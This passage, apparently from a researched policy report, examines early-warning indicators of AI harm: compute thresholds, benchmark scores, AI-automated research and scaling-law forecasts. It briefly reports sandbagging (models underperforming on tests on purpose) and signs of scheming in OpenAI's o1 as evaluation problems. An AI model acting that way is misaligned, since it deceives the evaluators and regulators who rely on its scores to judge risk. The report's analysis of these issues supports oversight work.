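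Another problem is that developers can train for the chosen benchmarks once they are published. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two of the eight benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the two early. Questions that participants can find can also end up in a developer's training data, which would raise the model's score without any new ability and lead to false alarms. Misses are likely too, since a developer may train a model to refuse or fail, or the model may do badly of its own accord, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

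Testers have some defences. They can keep questions private, and Frontier Model Forum members sometimes test versions of a model that refuse less. Vaccaro and colleagues' spot checks would show when scores and uplift have diverged. These defences require money and access that an outsider counting chips doesn't need.

### Compute by kind and purpose

The third way still measures the start of the causal chain, but records how a training run divides its compute among kinds of training. Two runs can have the same FLOP total even if one consists almost entirely of predicting general text and the other uses a third of its compute to reward the model for working code. Because the total is calculated from these parts, the parts provide at least as much information about harm, and they are available at the same time.

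Some companies already use a simple version of this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers let models below a FLOP threshold skip the full assessment unless they have specialised capabilities, as a model trained mainly on biological sequence data might. The kind of training probably helps predict hacking ability too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, so dangerous capabilities emerge unevenly.

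In the invented year described earlier, developers carry out 100 large runs, and four of them produce a dangerous skill. Suppose the skill is hacking, and 20 of the runs use much of their compute to reward the model for solving software tasks. If all four dangerous runs are among those 20, a regulator who investigates only the 20 gets 16 false alarms, instead of the 96 from investigating all 100, and misses none of the dangerous runs. The warning is more specific and arrives no later.

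But the regulator would have to trust the developer about what the compute was for. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer rented without knowing what the customer ran on them, and a customer who wants to avoid scrutiny could describe a run as something harmless. Plans also change during training. And splitting up the total doesn't account for developers continuing to find ways to get the same capability from less compute.

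### Harms that nobody listed

An indicator built for one harm will miss others. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, didn't include scheming in its list of dangerous capabilities. As Pistillo points out, testers found signs of scheming in the company's o1 model a year later. Precise indicators built from the 2023 list would not have covered it. A compute threshold doesn't depend on such a list, so it can draw attention to a powerful model whose dangers nobody has thought of yet.

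Even a list that includes the right harms can mislead people about which to watch most closely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports tests of one model across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The most worrying uplift was in radiological risk and the least worrying in biological risk, so a regulator with an excellent biology indicator would have been watching the area of least concern. The paper adds that general benchmarks alone could not have predicted this pattern. The result favours several specific indicators over one specific indicator or a general score.

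Suppose that one of the four dangerous runs among the 100 is outside the 20 that the regulator investigates, because its hacking skill came from general training. The regulator now has 17 false alarms and one miss, compared with 96 false alarms and no misses under the plain threshold. The sharper indicator is still better if one miss does less harm than 79 false alarms. That may be true when an alarm means a fortnight of extra tests and a miss means an ordinary data breach. It is hard to believe when a miss could lead to a pandemic, and Vaccaro and colleagues also consider misses the worse error in this field.

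Advocates of sharper indicators can reply that nobody has to abandon the old ones. The Frontier Model Forum recommends general knowledge benchmarks alongside specialised ones because they can catch jumps that the specialised tests miss, and it treats any large departure from past patterns as a reason to investigate further. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring how fast AI is progressing, establishing the normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it, without modelling a particular route to harm.

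These are sensible backstops, but to do their job they have to be vague about which harm to expect. Better design can make a warning more specific when people already have the harm in mind, but some vagueness is worth keeping in an indicator meant to catch unforeseen harms.

### A fair comparison

If the vagueness comes from how indicators are built, a redesigned indicator should predict better than the old one at equal lead time. To test this, researchers would record both indicators for the same models on the same day, fix the cut-off scores in advance, and, once the outcomes are known, count misses and false alarms on models that weren't used in the design. A precursor test for scheming, for example, should at least predict scheming better than a general capability score does. That should not be hard, because in Apollo's data a general index correlated only 0.41 with scheming scores, and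 the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial comes close to such a comparison. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 beginners worked through tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus, 77 people with AI systems and 76 with only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence. Four did with AI and five without it, so by this measure AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people got through each. The group with AI was ahead on 21 of them. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

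Step counts and completion rates came from the same people over the same eight weeks, so using the finer measure, step counts, did not shorten the warning time. So few people finished that the completion rate was unlikely to reveal a modest effect. The trial cannot show whether reaching later steps predicts eventual success, though Hong and colleagues think it may. A repeat with newer models would test this. If completion rates rise on the tasks where the 2025 step counts already favoured AI, the step counts will have given an early warning that the 2025 completion rates did not.

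## The case that there is no single chain to measure along

A third view is that an indicator has no fixed place on a chain from chips to harm, because its distance from harm depends on which harm someone fears and who would cause it. People who blame distance for vague warnings and people who blame design usually picture the same single chain.

Suppose a new *frontier model*, one of the most capable of its day, scores very highly on a hacking test. Small-time criminals may have to wait until they can download a model this good, so the score gives early warning of their attacks. But the developer already has the model running on its own computers, so an accident there could happen on the day of the test, before anyone has read the score. A hostile government might have started training its own model a year earlier, in which case its chip purchases would have been a better warning than the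 score.

### When capability feeds back into research

AI companies increasingly use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. The extreme of that trend is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

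Even partial automation of AI research turns the causal chain into a loop. Deployed capability used to come late in the chain, one step before harm. If researchers use a model to build the next one, its capability is also an input, as chips are. The data-processing inequality assumes that causes run one way, so it doesn't apply directly to a loop.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a simple equation for the loop:

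pace of capability = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is frontier capability, on a scale from 0 (an "Automated Coder") to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). K is the developer's compute, and x is the share of it that goes to capabilities research. The exponent ε sets how strongly research responds to compute. It is one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. A developer would need a hundredfold increase in research compute to get the same tenfold gain, so counting only chips would miss the larger input, which is the capability of the model itself.

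The paper's baseline assumes that half the compute goes to capability research, 5% goes to safety research, and no constraints slow the developer. The index then takes about 15 months to rise from 0 to 0.5 and only 3 more to reach 1. A forecaster who extrapolated from the average pace at month 15 would predict another 15 months instead of 3. These values are assumed, not measured, but they show how a feedback loop can make the remaining lead time much shorter than past progress suggests.

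Even chips might not stay at the start of the chain. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that AI will probably outperform the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. She thinks such systems could control robots within a year or two of that, and that the robots could run chip factories. Chip output would then depend partly on AI capability.

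### Indicators of automated research

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues write that observers disagree about how to read this indicator. Some see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

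Company executives like to announce what share of their code AI writes. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarizes an interview in which Cotra says she would rather know what share of pull requests (proposed code changes) AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. She also wants to know how much higher-level decision-making companies give to AI.

Review matters because human effort has shifted to it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) is based partly on interviews with 20 people who build software-engineering agents, which are AI systems that write and change code. Eighteen of them used such agents in their own daily work, although the researchers had not recruited them for that. They described spending less effort on writing code and more on checking it. If AI also takes over the checking, one of the main things slowing the loop will be gone.

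Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a longer list of measures, including how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and how a company divides its compute. They advise reading the measures together. If AI is involved in more high-stakes decisions and reviewers also find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. Anterola and colleagues' check for a break in the trend of AI progress comes last in the loop, because it can't detect anything until automation has produced a better model.

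| Indicator | Place in the loop | What a rise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research tasks | Before researchers use the model | Whether the skill is useful in real research |
| Share of code that AI writes | Early use | Whether people still direct and check the work |
| Share of changes that AI both writes and reviews | Use without a human check | Whether the code advances research |
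| High-stakes decisions that AI makes | Choosing what to work on | Whether the choices are good |
| Break in the trend of a capability index | After a full turn of the loop | Why progress sped up |

### What the laboratories have measured

Fortune (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

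Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates that producing eight times as much code raises research output per person to about 2.5 times its old level. He assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. Under these assumptions, a standard economic formula gives a figure of 8^0.5, or 2.83, which he lowers to allow for AI helping less with the most important code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines as the job needs, as an earlier METR trial tentatively suggested, the figure falls to around 2.

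Research also needs compute. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb in which the overall speed-up in progress equals the labour speed-up to the power 0.55 times the increase in compute to the power 0.45. With compute held constant, a labour speed-up of 2.83 times gives an overall speed-up of 1.77 times. That fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. So an eightfold change in the indicator that is easiest to count may go with less than a twofold change in the pace of progress, which is what people worry about.

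The overall figure could also give a late warning. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress attributable to AI, which Kwa estimates would not be reached until researchers were about 3.5 times as productive as before AI. If compute also grew eightfold over the two years this might take, progress would be 5.1 times as fast by the time the threshold was reached, because the threshold excludes progress from extra chips.

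Even a perfect measure of today's speed-up would not show how much the next model will add. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests estimating this as γ × S_K, where γ is how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies of the AI, and S_K is the share of research spending that goes on running it. With invented values of γ = 2 and S_K = 20%, a 1% gain in capability would add 0.4% to research effort. If S_K were 60%, it would add 1.2%. Outsiders can't tell which share is closer to the truth, because there is almost no data on what laboratories spend on inference.

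Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has looked for acceleration in the results. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on one of its newest models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

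The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to acceleration, since it can pass half with no visible effect on the trend. But Argon's score shows a problem with trend breaks too. They come late in the loop and are fairly specific signs that progress has sped up, but an outsider who saw the score could not tell whether the cause was better AI researchers or a bigger data centre.

At the end of November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a rather different impression. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release, with four in about five weeks. He didn't claim that the loop runs on its own. Both accounts could be true, since a company can release models faster without each one being further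 ahead, and AI may be helping to sustain a trend that would otherwise have flattened. An executive's remark is also weaker evidence than a measured index, although this one is more recent.

AI seems to help most where results are easy to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research on their own. It also lists reasons why this evidence might not settle how much agents speed up research in general, since a company can automate much of its engineering while people still choose the problems.

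### Models that nobody outside has seen

A developer may use a model for months (perhaps seven in GPT-4's case) before announcing its benchmark scores. Inside the company, deployed capability comes before the public benchmark score, which reverses the usual order of the links.

During those months, the model can speed up research and do damage. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, didn't depend on customers having access to OpenAI's models.

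Cotra worries about a more deliberate version of this, drawn from the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. In it, the leading company gets so far ahead that it can release products only slightly better than its rivals' and keep its best model secret. A dangerous acceleration could then be well under way before any public score moved.

She therefore wants companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, whether or not they are releasing anything. Mogensen and Stockton give the example of updating scores for key skills, such as hacking and software engineering, every three months. This would give the public an earlier sign without requiring a new test. Three months may be too long in a fast loop, though. In the 18-month scenario above, the report in month 15 would show the index halfway up, and the next would show it at the top. Sarma and colleagues want more frequent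 monitoring for this reason, with several indicators tracked in real time.

Cotra would not sound an alarm on internal scores alone. She says benchmarks are "clean and contained" while real work is messy and open-ended, so scores tend to exaggerate how much of a job AI can take over. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, people also replace it and lose the long record needed to see a trend. She wants some real-world measure first, and considers observed productivity the ultimate one, above all inside the AI companies. Controlled trials can measure this, but their results so far are mixed.

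Waiting for productivity data normally means giving up lead time, because a model has to be in use before anyone can observe its effect on users. Inside an AI laboratory, however, the same data still come early for the next model. If a company's researchers become twice as productive this spring, that gain is both an observed effect of their current model and an input to the one they will finish next year. Cotra can therefore ask for real-world evidence and still hope for a warning.

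The data are commercially sensitive, and there is some disagreement about who should see them. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published industry-wide totals, for measures such as AI's use in high-stakes decisions. Cotra doubts that totals would hide much, because there are so few leading companies that people could guess each one's figures. She sees the appeal of a confidential regulator but thinks public disclosure would be more useful, because nobody yet knows which indicators matter most and interpreting them calls for open scientific argument. She thinks a small agency short of technical staff might not interpret the evidence quickly enough or convince the public. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to publish alone, and they think outsiders' guesses from indirect signs would be far less reliable than the companies'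 own monitoring.

Input indicators have an advantage when a company keeps a model secret. The company can withhold benchmark scores, but it can't easily hide a gigawatt data centre, and the EU's duty to notify may apply even to a model it never sells. From the data centre or a notification, a regulator could learn that there is probably a model to ask about, though not what the model can do.

### How capabilities spread

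Criminals and others with little money depend on a capability becoming widely available. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to ten months, depending on the tests. So if a closed model shows a new hacking skill at release, defenders might have four to ten months before anyone can download something similar. If the developer had disclosed the skill seven months before release, defenders would have 11 to 17 months.

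A downloaded model also needs chips to run on, and the best open models can be very large. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single high-end gaming chip could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, so the real gap may be longer. Still, the estimate suggests that the need for expensive hardware protects people for months rather than many years.

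This is a much better warning than a chip order. A frontier score identifies a particular skill, though not an attacker, and it allows a rough estimate of when open models will have that skill, because they have so far kept catching up. For this group of people, a benchmark score from an expensive model is therefore both early and fairly specific, a combination that the common claim about distance implies is rare.

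The current rush to replace encryption may turn out to be an example. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported on 3 December that American agencies and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The calls followed recent advances in breaking codes, and Mowshowitz was still waiting for the details. He warned that AI will gain abilities nobody had thought to list, and that some of the consequences could be terrifying if the closed models of American companies were not well ahead. On this view, that lead gives everyone else time to replace their encryption.

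The lead time can also shrink or disappear. Someone who steals the model's weights or gets past the closed version's safeguards doesn't need to wait for an open model. The gap between open and closed models is an average over many skills, so a particular skill could reach open models sooner, especially if their developers decide to train for it. Defenders get no benefit from the gap if they hear about the skill only when the open model appears.

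The way a developer releases a model can change the danger without changing the model's benchmark scores. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying the expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers and lower if only approved customers have access. It can be higher for open weights, since users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety training. If the factor were 0.2 for approved customers and 3 for open weights (both invented numbers), publishing the weights of a model previously limited to approved customers would make the expected harm 15 times as large.

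### A chain for each harm and each actor

Someone who thinks that distance matters can accept nearly all of this and reply that a chain reappears once people specify the harm and the actor. For example, a gang might break into hospital computers with a downloaded model. A frontier developer first trains a model with the necessary skill, an open-weight developer matches it some months later, the gang gets chips that can run the open model, and the break-in follows. The frontier model's score comes earlier, but the open model's score better predicts whether the gang will succeed.

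The loop is not a fatal objection either, because nothing can affect its own past. Over time it becomes a longer chain, in which this year's model speeds up research, the research produces next year's model, and that model causes the harm. New chips enter at each step, which makes this more of a network than a line, but the strong inequalities for networks cover that case. The laboratories' figures even seem to fit the familiar pattern. The share of code AI writes rose early but gave only a vague sign of acceleration, while Google's capability index can detect acceleration only after it has begun.

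So the reply rescues the theorem, but it doesn't give each indicator a fixed position. Whether a frontier benchmark score is early or late depends on which harm and which actor are being considered. The score comes months before the gang's attack, but it may come too late to warn of an accident inside the laboratory that built the model. A regulator responsible for both can't rely on a single ranking of the indicators.

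The reply works less well for the loop in practice. A forecaster who wanted to say how far this year's capability is from the harm would need to know how many more generations of models will come before it, which depends on how strongly each generation speeds up the next. Laboratories have begun to publish the share of their code that AI writes. But the strength of the loop also depends on how much compute they use to run AI on their own research, and they publish almost nothing about that.

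## How much is lost between compute, training loss and benchmark scores

Developers want to know how well a model will perform before they pay to train it, so they have studied the first links of the chain, from compute to training loss to benchmark scores, more closely than the rest. Their results provide a test of the two explanations for vague warnings. If every link adds its own variation, scores should be harder to predict from compute than loss is, however people measure them. If the vagueness comes from poor indicators, better ones should recover much of the information that seems to be lost.

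### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

A model's final loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the usual formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even with unlimited compute because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the error that more compute can remove, and it shrinks as C grows because the exponent b is negative. If b is −0.1, for example, ten times as much compute leaves 79% of the removable error, whatever the size of the run. A developer can therefore estimate a, b and c from a few small runs and extrapolate to a large one.

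The curve is probably so smooth because loss is an average over a vast number of predictions. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a small model on an artificial task with 16 separate rules. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time it learned another rule. Ordinary text contains far more than 16 things to learn, so the drops would merge into a smooth curve. This smoothness makes loss easy to forecast, but a poor guide to which skill a model has just acquired.

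Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, describe the traditional way to predict a benchmark score, which has two steps. The power law above turns compute into loss, and an S-shaped curve then turns loss into a score:

score = g + r × σ(k × (L₀ − L))

Here g is the score from guessing, r is the room for improvement above g, L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half of that improvement, and k sets how steeply the score rises. The function σ rises from 0 to 1. Some researchers measure L on general text, and others measure it on the benchmark's own questions.

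Suppose, with invented numbers, that the irreducible loss is 1.5, the removable part is 0.6 at 10^24 FLOP, and b is −0.1. Each question has four options, so g is 25% and r is 75%. With L₀ at 1.98 and k at 20, the formulas give these results:

| Training compute | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.26 | 25% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.10 | 31% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.98 | 64% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.88 | 91% |

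The loss falls steadily, while the score hardly moves at first and then climbs by about 30 points at a time. The S-curve by itself removes no information, because the exact score would be enough to calculate the loss, but it magnifies errors. In the steep part, a loss forecast that is 1% too high makes the predicted score seven or eight points too low. In the flat part, two models with different losses get almost the same score, and the questions on a limited test are too few to distinguish them.

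### What OpenAI could forecast about GPT-4

Shortly after GPT-4's main training run started, OpenAI used models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which wasn't in the training data. Before training ended, it also used models trained with at most one-thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

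To forecast GPT-4's HumanEval results, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecasts were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only for problems that every small model solves at least occasionally, because a pass rate near zero is almost impossible to estimate. This seriously limits its use as a warning, since a dangerous new skill may well be one that no small model shows at all.

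Some abilities could not be predicted. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, and models had been getting worse at it as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating it would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

An independent forecaster tried to predict GPT-4's loss from its inputs, and then its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from that loss. The forecast assumed that OpenAI had made no significant improvements in its methods. In *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, the forecaster judged that the predictions of loss and of some capabilities had been fairly accurate. This is encouraging for outsiders, although it is one case and the forecaster was assessing their own predictions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*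 (2024) still described how far ahead anyone could predict a new model's specific capabilities as an open question.

### Why scores follow compute less closely than loss does

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for where predictability breaks down. They tested five families of open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Many of the models were *checkpoints*, copies saved partway through training. For each question, they calculated how strongly a family's results correlated with training compute, and repeated this for several ways of scoring the same answers.

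For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, compute had a correlation above 0.75 with the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer when any text could come next. Converting the logarithms back into probabilities made no difference, because the correlation was based on rank order. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options reduced the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40%. Marking each answer simply right or wrong lowered the correlations again. The Brier score, which takes account of the model's confidence, correlated with compute no better than the probabilities used to calculate it. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

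Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from compute mostly because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a question has two options, and a larger model gives the correct one a probability of 4%, up from 1% in a smaller model, but gives the wrong one 8%, up from 0.5%. The log-likelihood of the correct answer has improved, but its share of the two has fallen from 67% to 33%, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, but that for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out over many questions, because shifting probability between two wrong answers may or may not change which answer wins.

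The same model answering the same question looks predictable or unpredictable depending on the scoring, which partly supports those who blame the design of indicators. But the big drop in predictability came when the wrong answers entered the calculation, before the results were rounded to right or wrong. Tempting wrong answers matter a great deal to anyone who relies on the model, and log-likelihood is predictable partly because it leaves them out. The wrong answers are therefore a separate source of variation between loss and score, as those who blame distance would expect. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer on each question, but they don't know whether such forecasts would hold up for larger models.

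### Sudden jumps in ability

The worst case for a warning system is a skill that appears with no visible build-up. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes the standard 2022 definition of an *emergent ability*, which is one that smaller models lack, larger models have, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the main objection, which Schaeffer and others raised in 2023, that many of these jumps may come from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it will solve 11%, and at 95% it will solve 60%. The score for final answers therefore stays near zero and then leaps, even if accuracy per step improves steadily. For jumps of this kind, a finer measure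 would give an earlier warning.

Better scoring doesn't remove all the jumps, though. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, which determine chance features of a run such as the model's starting parameters. At some sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could add numbers longer than any they had seen in training and those that failed almost completely. The groups remained distinct when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marks with a continuous measure of error.

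They found a similar split in real language models. They replaced the final layers of Qwen2.5, an open model, with random values 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture of exam questions and news. When a tenth of the mixture was exam questions, only some copies of the version with half a billion parameters learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, but all copies of a version three times as large did.

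In these experiments, runs with the same compute ended with different abilities, so nobody could have predicted which run would succeed, even from a perfect measurement of compute. Compute could still help forecast the odds of success, because the share of successful runs in the addition experiment rose fairly gradually with size. But a developer that trains only one very large model could get either result.

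Luck may affect larger models less. Baherwani and colleagues studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, training each size with ten random seeds. On a task that required repeating a pattern, all ten models succeeded at the two largest sizes, while some of the smaller ones never did. The larger models also learned the skill earlier on average. Learning coincided with a change in the models' attention, which determines which earlier words they use to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, it gained most of the skill. Luck therefore probably matters little for skills a large model can easily learn, and more for those at the edge of what it can learn, where a regulator would be looking for new dangers.

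*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports that a signal inside the model can give some notice of a jump. Howe forecast when individual small models would acquire a skill, then tested the method on two new set-ups. The true time fell within the forecast range in ten of ten runs on one and nine of ten on the other. The method also gave no false alarms on 33 models whose data or design prevented them from learning the skill. This is a much better record than that of Apollo's precursor tests for scheming, but the models were tiny and the skills were simple. A signal that appears during training also gives at most weeks or months of notice.

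### Formulas for individual benchmarks

Averages are easier to forecast than single scores. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) predicted the average error over 17 tasks for models trained with more than 20 times the compute of those used to fit its formula. But an average doesn't show which task a model is about to master, so the forecast is somewhat less specific about the kind of harm.

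Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sorted the 46 individual tasks in the same data by how performance changed as loss fell. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

The choice of validation text also changed the results. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, the two groups followed the same curve of score against loss when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better for their level of loss. On a test of questions about conversations, changing the validation text reversed which group looked better. A regulator who set a limit on validation loss would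 therefore have to specify the text carefully.

Some of the irregular curves may reflect the experiments more than AI itself. The CommonsenseQA curve changed direction in one set of experiments but was clean in another, and the two sets differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one set of experiments because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may overcome these problems, which would support the view that design is at fault.

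A team at Apple has since reported much better forecasts. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip loss and fit accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A ÷ C^α

Q is accuracy after a correction for guessing, and A and α are positive numbers that differ for each benchmark. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so accuracy approaches 100%. The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. In a comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. The direct formula's errors ranged from half a point on one set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school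 maths problems.

Forecasting benchmark scores directly from compute can be more accurate than going through training loss, because nobody knows a model's loss before training it. The two-step method has to calculate the loss from compute, which adds a second set of fitting errors without adding information.

Krajewski and colleagues' results conflict with Lourie and colleagues' less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, chose twelve popular benchmarks, used one training recipe, kept the amount of training text in proportion to model size, and fitted their formula only to results at least five points above guessing. Lourie and colleagues used 46 tasks without selecting among them. Accuracy seems to be quite predictable for a developer that keeps its methods fixed, but not necessarily for an outsider comparing developers whose methods differ. The Apple team also trained some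 models on C4 alone, and these stayed at the level of guessing on code and maths, which nobody could have predicted from compute without information about the data.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found the same dependence on data in more than 6,000 checkpoints. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, even if their designs were very different, while changing the data moved the curve substantially. Recording the kind of training alongside the FLOP total, as in the earlier proposal to divide up compute by purpose, should therefore make forecasts more precise without reducing lead time. The curves also held for a model that never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, so its loss on the questions was improving while its score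 stayed at chance.

Models of scientific data also give mixed results. In *Predict before you train* (2026), lower loss correlated with better performance across 141 checkpoints of a particle physics model, so physicists could estimate the compute needed to reach a performance target. This held within one family of models and for the tasks tested. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that loss fell smoothly in models of chemical structures, but in some settings did not predict their performance on downstream tasks.

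### Reading more from a model's predictions

Training loss averages millions of predictions into one number, which discards information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network that forecasts a model's benchmark scores from the first 20% of its training run, using the scores so far and the model's probabilities for 256,000 words. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-curve, even though the S-curve used the model's true future loss.

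Hu and colleagues also built one version of their network that used only the average loss and another that used no loss information. On eight of the ten main benchmarks, the version with the average loss did worse than the one without any. Averaging therefore seems to explain part of the weak link between loss and scores, and a developer can avoid it by keeping the individual loss values. The original network's uncertainty ranges were fairly accurate, since the band that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

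Truong and colleagues replace loss with an estimate of the model's ability, much like the estimates exam boards make for students. In their formula, each question has its own difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability and that difficulty. In data from 6,612 checkpoints, ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Because the difficulties are already known, 50 questions per benchmark are enough to estimate a new model's ability.

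In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's solution to a problem and measure how well it predicts each word from the words before it. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still predict some of the crucial steps. From these predictions they calculate 80 statistics, such as how often the expert's word was among the model's top five guesses, or how uncertain the model was at important points.

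They tested the method on 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and on six hard benchmarks in maths, science, programming and general knowledge. Three stronger AI models wrote the expert solutions. The researchers used the results on four benchmarks to learn how to combine the 80 statistics, then ranked the models on the other two, and repeated this for every possible split. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Loss on general web text scored 0.36. A single well-chosen statistic scored 0.54, three together scored 0.78, and a weighted combination of all 80 scored 0.81.

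A second test was closer to a forecast. Patel and colleagues took OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and fitted curves to its results from the first 80,000 steps of training. They then predicted its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, roughly 18 times as much compute. The errors, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Statistics from expert solutions | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
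| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
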